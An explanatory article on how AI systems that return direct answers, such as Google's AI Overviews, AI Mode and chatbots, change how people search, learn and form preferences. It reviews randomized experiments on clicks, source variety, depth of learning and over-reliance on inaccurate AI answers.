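# How AI systems that give direct answers affect search, deliberation and preference formation

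## What direct-answer systems are and what they replace

A direct answer is a finished statement or recommendation that a computer system returns instead of, or above, a list of sources or options. An answer system is any AI system that returns direct answers, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, the tools that write AI summaries at the top of many search pages, and shopping assistants that name a product to buy. Before these systems spread, people who wanted to know something online mostly got a ranked list of links and worked out the answer themselves.

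Search is finding and inspecting sources or options before settling on one. Deliberation is weighing the reasons for and against a belief or an action. Preference formation is coming to want one thing more than another, which often happens during search and deliberation. An answer system can shorten all three. Researchers disagree about what people lose when it does, and about whether it can harm someone whom nobody has threatened, deceived or tried to steer.

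Suppose a woman has a new job in a city she barely knows and needs to rent a flat. She can spend about 1,200 a month and would like a short commute. She types "flats to rent near central station" into an ordinary search engine and gets listings sites, a map, a letting agent's advertisement and a forum thread of tenants complaining about landlords. She opens a dozen listings and finds that the cheap flats are above bars. One flat is two stops further out than she had planned to look, but it has a balcony, which she had not thought about until she saw it. She reads the forum thread, rules out one agency, gets bored and books three viewings.

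With an assistant, she can instead write, "Find me a good flat under 1,200 within half an hour of work." A few seconds later, it recommends a recently renovated one-bedroom flat on Mill Lane, on a quiet street 22 minutes from her office by train, for 1,150 a month, with a link for booking a viewing. All of that may be true, and the flat may well be better than anything she would have found alone. She also has her evening back, but she might never see the balcony. If the assistant had named three or four flats for her to choose from, those would be a generated set.

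### How a system produces an answer

Google has described its method in some detail, and other systems that search the web work in broadly similar ways. Google has two main products of this kind, AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above ordinary search results. AI Mode is a separate tab that, according to *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026), replaces the ranked list with generated prose and takes follow-up questions.

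According to Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025), an AI Overview appears only when the company's systems predict that it will add something to the usual results and have high confidence in its quality. Users don't see this test, and Google does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders have to measure how often summaries appear. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending queries through Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. Summaries appeared for 13.7% of all the queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A person who types a full question, as the renter did with her assistant, is much more likely to get a written answer than a person who types keywords.

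Next, a language model (a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce prose) interprets the request by turning it into several narrower searches. Google calls this "query fan-out". Its guide for website owners gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. The renter did not say what she meant by a "good" flat, so the model has to turn the word into something a computer can look up, such as a recent renovation or a low crime rate. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), a study of earlier answer systems, 17 of 21 participants raised the lack of human input into how the systems generated answers and selected sources. One participant wanted the system to ask further questions "instead of assuming the context".

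The searches then go to an index, the stored catalogue of web pages that also feeds ordinary results, and Google's ranking systems pull out pages that look relevant. Engineers call this process of fetching documents and having the model write from them retrieval-augmented generation. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were missing from the first page of results for the same query. The cited domains were on the whole more credible than the first-page ones, so the difference is not a sign of worse sourcing. But a user who checks a summary against the results below it may be looking at different material from what the summary cites.

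The model writes a synthesis from the retrieved pages. A list of links involves no such step, and the synthesis can be wrong even when the sources are sound. Xu and colleagues split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% had no support in the text that the researchers could retrieve. Some of that 7.0% may reflect pages their software failed to read in full. Their figures imply roughly 7,600 summaries with about 13 claims each, so a combined rate of 11% means that the average summary contained more than one claim that its citations did not support.

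Last, the system may attach links. Google writes that it is training its models to decide when and how to link, for instance by including a hyperlink when the user probably wants to finish a task on a website, such as booking tickets. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced another round of changes to how links appear. A chatbot that answers only from what its model learned in training skips retrieval, so it has no retrieved pages to support its answer.

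### Which decisions move from the user to the system

When the renter worked from a list, she chose which sources to read and which to distrust, and she found that a forum thread was more useful to her than an agent's advertisement. When she uses the assistant, its retrieval step makes those choices for her, and she may never learn that tenants had complained about anyone.

The assistant also narrows the options. It reduced a dozen flats to one and left no trace of the eleven it rejected. It needed a standard of relevance before it could return anything, whereas the list let the renter revise what she was looking for as she read. The assistant also determines when the search ends. A page of listings has no obvious end, so the renter stops when she is satisfied or fed up, but by the time she receives a recommendation, the search is already over.

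Other parties already influenced what renters saw before direct-answer systems existed. Search engines have always put some pages where most people see them and others where few people look, and landlords have always paid for prominence. A human letting agent who shows a client one flat also selects on the client's behalf. The renter doesn't have to accept Mill Lane. She can open the link, ask for ten more flats, or go back to the listings sites. The system makes decisions for her by default, but she can take back any of them with some effort.

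### From ranked lists to written answers

Before the 1980s, people with a hard question often took it to a librarian, who interviewed them briefly to find out what they needed and then pointed them to material. Web search engines removed the interview. For decades, their basic method was to index documents, retrieve those that matched a query, rank them, and leave the reading to the user.

Google added direct answers to its results page gradually. Its "knowledge panels" displayed facts from a database in a box, which worked for simple facts such as the height of a mountain but for little that was more complicated. The "featured snippet", the subject of *Direct Answers in Google Search Results* (2020), copied a passage from a web page and placed it above the ranked results. Snippets could be badly wrong. In 2021, one named Kannada, which has some 40 million speakers, as the ugliest language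 in India. AI Overviews were available in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 countries and territories by 2025, and AI Mode opened to everyone in the United States in May 2025, as Google's *AI in Search* announced.

Information scientists were arguing about direct answers well before that. Potthast raised the problem at a seminar in November 2019. His abstract in the seminar's report, *Conversational Search* (2020), says that users gain speed and convenience in return for accepting errors and a narrower range of hypotheses from which to decide. *The dilemma of the direct answer* (Potthast, Hagen and Stein, 2021) traces how search engines went from compiling sources to recommending a single source, and then to extracting the answer from it. Users seemed to like the change, but the three researchers thought it had greater drawbacks for both users and developers than it appeared to.

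*Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers at Google, treats the ranked list as a defect because a selection of possible answers puts "a rather significant cognitive burden on the user". It argues that people want a domain expert, and proposes replacing the index, retrieval and ranking with one model that would write a single answer from many documents and cite its evidence, much as a good Wikipedia article does. It acknowledges that the language models of the time fell short of this because they made things up and could not identify the documents that supported their statements.

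Google has not adopted the engineering part of that proposal, and its systems still retrieve pages from an index before the model writes. But users now see the kind of result it proposed, a prose answer with sources where the list of results used to be.

Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, replied with a technical objection and an objection about what search is for. The technical objection was that language models manipulate the form of language without any grasp of meaning, and so cannot reason or do arithmetic except by luck. Later models have made that claim very hard to defend. The objection about the purpose of search does not depend on how good the models are.

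Shah and Bender asked readers to imagine a person who types, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The web holds pages from government offices and charities, but also from predatory companies. A single synthesized answer hides that range, so the person cannot learn what kinds of help exist. Or imagine someone who needs a mattress and does not yet know what one should cost or which features to compare. Such a person works out criteria by browsing, and naming the best mattress means assuming criteria the buyer does not have yet. The renter has much the same problem in choosing help. They added that an answer tends to sound more final than a set of pointers.

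These cases are invented, and *Situating Search* doesn't measure whether people given a list build the better picture. Its claim for the list is sometimes modest. For a patient looking for a nurse's advice line, where the right number depends on the patient's insurer, it says only that a list of results gives the patient a chance of noticing this. It also says that a good human specialist would do better than both the list and the machine by asking questions. That leaves open how an answer system would compare if it asked questions too.

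### How common direct answers are now

Shah and Bender doubted that anyone had been asking for expert answers from a search engine, and called the idea "a technologist's dream". Most Americans now encounter such answers when they search. In a Pew Research Center survey run from 24 to 30 August 2026, 77% of US adults said they come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59% said they see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025 (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). *Methodology* (Reed, 2026) describes the survey panel as nationally representative and made up of randomly selected people.

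Eddy notes that the rise may have occurred because summaries have become more common, because people are noticing them more, or both. Self-reports can also miss cases, since some users may not realize that a machine wrote the text. The survey counts people rather than searches, so its finding that 59% of adults see summaries often is consistent with Xu and colleagues finding them on 13.7% of the trending queries they tested. At that rate, anyone who searches many times a week will see plenty of summaries.

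Pew reports that 76% of adults under 30 see summaries at least often, compared with 33% of those 65 and older. Only a quarter of people who have seen the summaries find them extremely or very useful, while about half find them somewhat useful. Among the same group, 58% have at least some trust in them, up from 53% a year earlier.

Google counted more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews worldwide in June 2026 (EconoTimes, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*). AI Mode, which drops the ranked list, is much smaller, with 6.8% of searches in one analytics firm's data for October 2026 (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*). The typical direct answer therefore still has a list of links underneath it. People also use chatbots for things they once searched for, including news, and many know the answers can be wrong. Haner (2026),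 in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, found that 57% of Americans who ever get news this way run into inaccurate information at least sometimes.

### Belief, preference and choice

A direct answer can affect a person's beliefs, preferences or choices, which everyday talk about "influence" tends to treat as one thing. A belief is something a person takes to be true, for example that Mill Lane is quiet. A preference is a ranking of one option above another that guides choice, as when a renter values a balcony more than a short commute. A choice is what the person does, such as signing for one of several flats.

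Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the renter that Mill Lane is quiet. Her choice may change because her belief changed, though she likes quiet as much as before. If the assistant leaves out the flat with the balcony, her choice may change without any false belief or new preference. Or the assistant may mention the renovation, and she starts to care about new kitchens. These cases look identical from the outside because she rents the flat on Mill Lane in all of them.

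To find out whether a direct answer makes any difference, researchers can decide at random who sees one. The two groups should then be alike in everything else, apart from chance differences, so a reliable gap between them afterwards is an effect of the answer. In *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Lieb (2025) found fewer clicks among users who saw an AI summary. That comparison was observational, so it cannot by itself separate the effect of the summary from the effect of whatever caused it to appear, such as the kind of question those users had asked.

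## Search: what people stop doing when the answer comes first

When the renter opened a dozen listings, she was looking for a good flat and also learning what flats in that city are like, such as what 1,200 a month buys, how much a longer train ride saves, and which streets have bars at ground level. A direct answer can find her a good flat, but she would learn almost nothing about the others from seeing one on Mill Lane.

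Some people searching for a flat only need to find one, because they have rented in the city for years and already know what is available. A newcomer also needs some idea of the range to tell whether a particular flat is a good one.

### When it pays to stop looking

Economists have a standard way to work out how long a person should keep searching. Suppose a renter is looking for a flat, and each flat's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Inspecting a flat takes time and is tedious, and c measures that burden in the same units. She can stop whenever she likes and take the best flat she has seen. She should inspect another flat as long as the expected gain from doing so exceeds c.

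Say the best flat so far has value z. The next one beats it with probability 1 − z, and when it does, the average improvement is half the remaining distance to 1, or (1 − z)/2. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of (1 − z)²/2. This gain shrinks as z rises, so at some point it falls to c and another inspection is no longer worth the trouble. Setting (1 − z)²/2 equal to c and solving for z gives the threshold:

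z = 1 − √(2c)

If c is 0.02, the threshold is 0.8, so the renter should keep looking until she finds a flat worth at least 0.8, then take it. One flat in five is that good, so she inspects five on average. The flat she takes is worth 0.9 on average. Subtracting 0.02 for each of the five inspections leaves 0.8, which is the expected value of the whole search before she starts.

Now suppose an assistant suggests a flat without any effort on her part. If that flat is worth more than 0.8, she should take it without searching. If it is worth 0.85, for example, she would have found a slightly better one on average by searching, but the effort would have outweighed the gain. A person who stops for that reason isn't being lazy or gullible. If the assistant's flat is worth only 0.6, she should search exactly as she would have without the assistant, because she wouldn't have settled for 0.6 anyway.

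An assistant can also make options easier to inspect, for instance by pulling the important facts out of each listing. If this lowers c from 0.02 to 0.005, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the average number of inspections doubles to ten. So in this model, help with inspecting options makes people search longer, even though a good enough finished answer would end the search.

The model's results depend on strong assumptions. The renter knows in advance that values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so she doesn't need to search for the second purpose, learning the range. She can also tell what any flat is worth to her as soon as she sees it, which assumes she already knows what she values, although people often work this out by looking.

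Suppose the first assumption fails, and she wrongly believes that nothing in her price range is worth more than 0.8. The same calculation on that shorter range gives her a threshold of about 0.62. When the assistant offers a flat worth 0.7, she takes it, though someone who knew the market would have held out for 0.8. The offer saves her the effort of searching, but searching was her best chance of noticing the mistake. If she had gone through the listings herself, there is a slightly better than even chance that the first flat to meet her threshold would have been worth more than 0.8 and shown her that she was wrong about the market.

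### Clicks with and without a summary

Nobody can observe a person's c or z, so researchers count clicks, which browser software can record. A click on a search result is roughly one inspection. The measure is crude because people also learn from the titles and extracts on the results page.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller description of the Pew panel behind the drop in clicks that Lieb reported. In March 2025, 900 US adults let software record their browsing, including 68,879 distinct Google queries. They clicked a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one, although the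 researchers counted a session as ended if someone left the browser for five seconds.

Because these figures are observational, the kind of question may explain part of the gap. A question with a short factual answer may need no click, with or without a summary on the page. Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the length and form of each query and for each panelist's habits, and the gap in clicks persisted. They could not control for other factors, such as how easy the question was. They also re-ran the searches in April to see which produced a summary, so some panelists may have seen a different page in March from the one in the data.

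Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning who saw AI Overviews. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who mainly used Google and Chrome, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it deleted AI Overviews as the page loaded and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. The remaining 295 got Google's AI Mode for every search. In each of the first two groups, more than 95% noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

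Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, while people whose extension hid it clicked 0.61 times. On the other searches, where there was no summary to hide, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times), which is good evidence that the summaries caused the gap. The paper first reported a 38% fall in clicks, and PPC Land gives 39.8% from the June 2026 version.

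72% of searches ended without a click when the summary was shown, compared with 54% when it wasn't. So out of every 100 searches with a summary, about 54 would have ended without a click anyway, the summary prevented a click in about 18, and 28 still led to one. People often left Google's results page without clicking long before AI summaries appeared. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to a public website, and AI summaries can explain only part of that.

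The effect per person over two weeks was modest. Both groups averaged a little under 100 searches. Hiding the summaries increased average visits to outside sites by between seven and eight, from about 51.

The summary's position seems to matter a great deal. When it sat at the top of the page, as it did more than 80% of the time, people clicked 0.32 times per search with it and 0.60 times without it. When it appeared further down, hiding it made no difference to clicks. The stopping model roughly predicts this, because an answer can only keep people from starting to look through the results if it comes first. But Google chose where to put each summary, and it may place them lower for queries where people want to visit a website anyway. Agarwal and Sen point out that only an experiment that varied the position at random could settle this.

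### Whether anyone misses the search

At the end of the two weeks, people with and without the summaries gave Google average scores of 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding things. If the summaries were saving people a lot of wasted effort, one might expect those who had them to be happier with Google.

The stopping model suggests that this is because the summaries help readers only a little. The last inspection before a person stops is worth only slightly more than the effort it takes, so replacing it with a summary should gain her little. Saving seven or eight clicks in a fortnight is too small a benefit to move anyone from a 4 to a 5 on a survey. Agarwal and Sen lean towards a different reading, that the summaries are useless to readers and only take visits away from other sites.

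Satisfaction scores can't show that nothing was lost either. A renter who never sees the flat with the balcony has no reason to be dissatisfied with her search. Her satisfaction is a reasonable measure of how the first job of search went, as far as she can tell, but a poor measure of whether she learned what else was available.

Google has argued that people who click after reading a summary make better visitors. That should be true if summaries mainly removed pointless clicks, since the remaining clicks would be the ones people had a real reason to make. Agarwal and Sen checked how long people stayed on the sites they opened and how often they left immediately, and found no difference between the groups. By those two measures, the summaries seem to have prevented worthwhile visits about as often as worthless ones, although time on a site is an imperfect measure because people can also stay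 a long time on a bad page.

In August 2026, Wang, Gleason and colleagues published a second randomized experiment, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*, with 1,100 participants who used Google in their everyday browsing. Lazuk (2026) reports in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* that removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches that led to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points. Agarwal and Sen, working separately, found a similar effect. Across all searches in their study, including those that never triggered a summary, hiding the summaries raised the share with a click from 40% to 50%.

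Wang and colleagues also had some participants use only AI Mode, for a week according to Dobler's *Studie* (2026). This cut the share of searches with a click by 18.8 points. Participants had fewer but longer search sessions, and they didn't ask more questions or run more searches within a session. They reported less trust and satisfaction, and felt less in control. According to Lazuk, they complained that the sources lacked variety and that particular websites were hard to reach. Their use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 points.

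Agarwal and Sen's AI Mode group was unhappy too, with average scores between 2.9 and 3.2 on questions where the other groups scored about 4. Many people in the group dropped out or installed other extensions to avoid AI Mode, so the true average is probably lower. Those who stayed clicked through on about 30% of searches, compared with 40% for people using Google as usual. That gap of about 10 points is smaller than the 18.8-point fall in the other experiment, perhaps partly because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation with AI Mode as one search, which gave each search more chances to include a click.

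The two experiments don't show that people dislike AI Mode in general, because both made people use it for every search. That included searches where they only wanted to reach a particular page, such as their bank's website, and a written answer was no use. People who choose AI Mode for questions that suit it may like it, but neither experiment tested this.

### Assistants that replace search and assistants that follow it

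Chatbots usually don't show a list of results beneath their answers, as Google does beneath its summaries, so their users might visit even fewer websites. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) examined browsing records from US households between October 2024 and July 2025, while OpenAI was adding web search to ChatGPT. Users visited an outside website after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. Nearly three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in those ten months.

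The comparison is lopsided because many ChatGPT sessions involve tasks that don't require a website, such as drafting an email or fixing code. Changes in people's ordinary searches after they start using ChatGPT are more informative. Shi and colleagues followed 45,386 households and found that searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly when a household started using ChatGPT, then fell to about 39% below their earlier level 20 to 30 weeks after adoption.

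Households choose when to start using ChatGPT, though, and whatever prompted them may also have changed how much they searched. Someone who starts using it to write a dissertation, for example, will search less once the dissertation is finished. So the researchers also studied a change whose timing OpenAI chose. On 5 February 2025, the company opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Households that had already been using ChatGPT without an account used it more afterwards, but their ordinary searches showed no detectable change overall compared with those of people using Google's chatbot Gemini. But among households that had never searched much, searches fell by 3.71 a week, or about 36%.

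Shi and colleagues suggest that this depends on what people were searching for. A chatbot can take over a search for product information or help with a task, but not one that was only a way of getting to a video or an argument on social media. Light searchers had done relatively more of the searches that a chatbot can take over. If Shi and colleagues are right, a chatbot is more likely to replace a search for a flat than a search for a football clip, since much of a flat search consists of collecting facts that an assistant can also collect.

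A 2026 study of browsing records linked the prompts people typed into assistants to the same people's searches and page visits. People tended to visit web pages after a search but before using an assistant, a difference of about 21 percentage points within the same person. This pattern held in a second month, contrary to the usual assumption that people ask an assistant first and then click out to the web.

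On this evidence, a typical renter might look through the listings first, then paste four of them into ChatGPT and ask which to view. She would already know something about the range of options before getting an answer, and the assistant would add a step to her search. In the stopping model's terms, she would already have made the five inspections.

But assistants also kept people away from the web. About 34% of the sessions that included an assistant had no visit to an outside website, compared with about 20% of the same people's sessions that centred on search. The timing of a search and a prompt can't prove that both belonged to the same task, and the study left out AI Overviews and AI Mode, where the answer arrives with the results. Its findings are broadly consistent with the experiments on Google, because people who go to a separate assistant have often looked around beforehand, while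 people who get a summary at the top of a results page have had no chance to.

### Whether people see less variety

A summary can draw on several pages that the reader would never have opened, so people who open fewer pages don't necessarily see less. People don't open many pages anyway. Even with the summaries hidden, Agarwal and Sen's participants clicked on fewer than one outside site per search.

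Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, compared the content of Google's AI answers with that of its ordinary results. They ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and again in 2025, covering 243 countries by the end, and collected 2.8 million results. To measure variety, they converted the text of each result into numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar numbers, and calculated how much the information differed. AI answers had less variety than ordinary results in every category of query.

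AI answers still looked more alike than search results after Aral and colleagues had a single model paraphrase a quarter of each to give them the same style. This suggests that the similarity among AI answers isn't only due to one model writing them all.

The AI answers also linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites and less often to smaller ones, but this finding is less certain. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), a comparison based on 14,212 queries, reports that AI answers shift visibility away from popular and institutional sites and towards sites that Google owns. The evidence on credibility also conflicts. Aral and colleagues found more low-credibility sources among the AI links, whereas Xu and colleagues found that the AI links were more credible on the whole. These studies used different queries at different times, and Google keeps changing the product. The safest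 conclusion is that AI answers draw on different sources from the ordinary results. Whether those sources are more popular or more credible may well depend on when they are measured.

The finding about variety also has limits. Nearly nine in ten of the queries came from three public collections of questions and searches, and only about 200 came from collections of shopping queries. More importantly, the study measured what Google displayed rather than what people read, and someone who opens only the first of ten varied results doesn't get more varied information from the other nine.

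Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, measured something closer to what people take in and found what looks like the opposite. The Washington Post ran an experiment on its website in October and November 2024, before it launched an AI search tool. The newspaper randomly assigned each reader to one of two versions when they first used the site's search box. In the ordinary version, 26,639 readers got a ranked list of articles. The other 10,922 got the same kind of list with an AI answer above it, which cited up to five articles.

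Readers with AI answers encountered a wider range of news, as measured by the effective number of topics. This is the number of equally read topics that would give the same spread. A reader who splits her attention evenly between five topics scores five, and one who reads almost entirely about the election scores close to one. The average reader's score rose from 4.58 to 5.55. For the audience as a whole, the score rose from 44.4 to 46.4, and the ten most popular topics' share of everything consumed fell from 41.1% to 36.7%.

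At the same time, readers came to have more in common. The share who encountered any of the most widely read topics rose from 37% to 55%. The usual fears about personalized media, that each reader will see less and that different readers will see different things, did not come true here.

They also searched 29% more often. They opened 18% fewer articles per search, but 6% more in total because of the extra searches. In both groups, about 21% of searches ended the visit, so the answers did not make people leave sooner. This is what the stopping model predicts when searching takes less effort. Someone reading the news has no single best article to find and no natural stopping point, so a quick answer to one question leaves her free to ask another.

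Most of the gain in variety depends on what the study counted as consumed. Lee and colleagues counted an AI answer if the page displayed it, whether or not the reader got past the first line, and inferred its topics from the articles it cited, not from its text. When they counted only the articles people opened, individual readers showed no significant change in how many topics they covered, although the audience as a whole still did. People do read some AI answers, so the answers should count for something, but the true gain for an individual reader is probably smaller than the headline figure.

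Even so, the two findings are compatible. Aral and colleagues compared the replies to a single query, while Lee and colleagues added up everything a reader met over several weeks. Suppose one renter reads three different accounts of each of two neighbourhoods, and another gets one account of each of five neighbourhoods from an assistant. The second learns about more neighbourhoods but has no way of knowing that tenants and letting agents disagree about any of them. AI answers can be narrower on every question and still leave people better informed across the range of questions, provided that people ask more questions or each answer covers several topics, both of which happened at the Post.

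The two studies also differ in their range of sources. Everything in the newspaper's experiment came from one publisher's archive, so the experiment could not detect a shift towards a few dominant websites. Lee and colleagues note this limit and warn that people could read about more topics while relying on fewer sources.

Sources can also be more varied across a population without being more varied for each person. Shi and colleagues found that ChatGPT's referrals were more spread out across the web than Google's when they pooled all the households, but not within individual households. Different people went to different websites, but each person still went to only a few.

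The variety that matters for the renter is within a single answer. She has one question with many possible answers, and she will stop asking once she has signed a lease. The newspaper's readers could make up for a narrow answer by asking another question the next day. The renter can do that only if she keeps looking before she signs, and she has no reason to keep looking if a flat already seems good enough.

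## Understanding: what people learn from a ready-made summary

Suppose the renter does keep looking, and asks her assistant to explain the city's neighbourhoods before she signs anything. It gives her three tidy, accurate paragraphs. She has learned something, but it isn't clear how much, or whether she would have understood the neighbourhoods better after an evening with a map and the forum thread.

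"Learning" could mean several things here. Someone using an AI assistant to look for a flat might know a fact, such as that Mill Lane is quiet. She might be able to explain that it is quiet because the street is a dead end and the nearest bars are across the railway. Or she might be able to apply what she knows to a new case. When an agent shows her a flat on a street the assistant never mentioned, she checks whether traffic can pass through it. People often know a fact without being able to explain it, and they can often repeat an explanation that they couldn't apply.

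Studies of AI summaries have tested understanding in three different ways, which accounts for some of their apparent disagreements. A true-or-false quiz tests whether people know a fact. Asking them to write advice for a friend comes closer to testing whether they can explain it. To test whether they can use it, researchers have to take the summary away and give them an unfamiliar problem.

### Advice written after a summary or a search

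Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, argue that people who learn from AI summaries end up with shallower knowledge than people who learn from web links, even when the core facts are the same. Someone with a page of links has to find sources, decide what matters and combine what they find. Melumad and Yun think people learn a good deal by doing this work, which a summary does for them. They tested the idea in seven experiments with 10,462 participants.

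*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers asked 1,104 people to imagine that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. One group researched the topic with Google and the other with ChatGPT, and then everyone wrote advice for the friend. Across the experiments, people who learned from AI summaries spent less time both learning and writing. Their advice was shorter, less original and more similar to other participants' advice.

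To test whether the gap arose because ChatGPT and Google had given people different information, Melumad and Yun let another 1,979 people type only one query. They then showed everyone the same prepared results, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. To rule out the choice of company as an explanation, they also had people research a healthier lifestyle on Google, using either ordinary results or an AI Overview. People who read the summaries still gave thinner advice. Adding live web links to the summaries did not remove the difference, which is less surprising given that people in Pew's browsing panel rarely clicked on a source cited in a summary.

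According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 independent readers rated advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found advice based on AI summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than advice based on web searches, and they were less willing to follow it.

These results are good evidence about the advice but weaker evidence about what its writers understood. Participants reported how many new things they had learned, how much thought they had put in and how far the advice felt like their own. The researchers combined these reports with human judgements and automated text analysis to decide whether knowledge was shallow or deep, as Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* explains. None of these measures tested whether participants could apply what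 they had learned, for example by rescuing a dying tomato plant. A person can understand gardening well and still write four lazy lines about it, especially when, as Hedrih points out, the pay doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. Later experiments found the same pattern with topics that mattered to participants personally, which makes laziness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

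Hedrih reports the direction of these differences but not their size, and experiments this large can detect small differences. If the gardening experiment divided its participants equally, each group had about 550 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen web searcher would outscore a randomly chosen ChatGPT user only about 55% of the time. The real differences may be much larger, but the number of participants is not evidence that they are.

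Participants also decided for themselves when to stop reading, so the experiments measure how much people choose to learn from a summary, which may be less than they could have learned from it. If the renter gets most of the understanding in half the time, she may reasonably be satisfied with that.

### True and false statements about politics

A UK trial found no such disadvantage. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the government's AI Security Institute, recruited 1,147 UK residents for *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025). Participants rated how far they agreed with 16 statements, half of them true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral),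 and rated the statements again. Ratings on the two topics a person did not research showed how much the ratings would have drifted anyway.

Research with either a chatbot or a search engine moved people slightly towards the truth. Average agreement shifted by less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. In the researchers' statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26 units. The improvement was 0.02 units larger with chatbots than with search engines (95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13).

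Luettgau and colleagues found no difference between chatbots and search in how much they raise political knowledge, but their conclusion that both raise it to the same extent is a little stronger than the data support. They had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. To show that the tools are equivalent, the whole interval would have to fit inside that range, and theirs extends beyond it on both sides. Chatbots could still be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. In a further study with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to flatter users' existing views or to argue for a particular side, and neither instruction made a detectable difference to belief in the statements.

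The British result and the gardening result can both be right. The British trial tested whether people held correct facts, since they only had to recognize a true statement to agree with it. Participants did not have to explain why crime had fallen or judge a new crime policy. A chatbot could easily be as good as a search engine at passing on facts but worse at preparing people to explain them.

The tasks also differed. The British participants had already rated the statements, so they had some idea of what they were trying to find out, and chatbots are very good at answering specific questions. Someone advising a friend about a garden is more like Shah and Bender's mattress buyer, who first has to work out what matters, which is already done in a summary. The renter faces both kinds of task. A chatbot will probably serve her as well as a search would if she wants to know the legal limit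 on a deposit, but the gardening experiment is the closer comparison if she wants to know what to look for in a neighbourhood.

The British chatbot users spent 17.9 minutes on their research, only slightly less than the search group's 19.8 minutes. Melumad and Yun's theory depends on summary readers doing less work, so it predicts only a small disadvantage for people who research for almost as long as everyone else. The British trial fits that prediction, but confirming it would require a harder test than rating statements.

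### When the summary is wrong

The summaries in the studies discussed so far were mostly accurate. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when they are inaccurate. Ninety people in the United States were asked to imagine running a delivery business and to choose between two SUVs, five times. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Fifty-one participants used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered questions in prose, and the rest used a search engine that returned links.

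The search engine showed no advantage on the experiment's first four pairs. People with the AI tool chose correctly 95% of the time and people with the search engine 92% of the time, too small a difference to show which group was more accurate. The AI group took 1.6 minutes per choice instead of 3.4 and enjoyed the experience much more.

The researchers picked the last pair because the tool tended to get it wrong. It mistook one car's cargo space with the seats up for its cargo space with the seats down. Accuracy in the AI group fell to 47%, compared with 93% in the search group. This is over-reliance, which means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong or does not fit the user.

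In the AI group, all 27 people who ended up with a wrong answer from the tool chose the wrong car, and all 24 who got a right answer chose the right one. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again about either car. Those who avoided the error seem to have done so mainly because of how they asked. Most of the people who pasted in the whole question got the error, while all 11 who split it into four or more queries got correct figures. Afterwards, the AI group rated its results as reliable as the search group rated its own.

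People who always follow a tool are exactly as accurate as the tool. In this experiment, the tool would have had to be right more than about 93% of the time for its users to beat people with a search engine. GPT-3.5 was the best model OpenAI offered to outside developers when the experiment ran in spring 2023, but it had no access to the web and is now very old. On questions like the cargo space of a Toyota, a current system would probably be right well over 93% of the time, and its users would save time without losing accuracy.

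Over-reliance is still a concern with better models, though a smaller one. Better models make fewer errors, but people who almost never see an error have even less reason to check. Checking is still useful, given how many unsupported claims Xu and colleagues found in Google's summaries.

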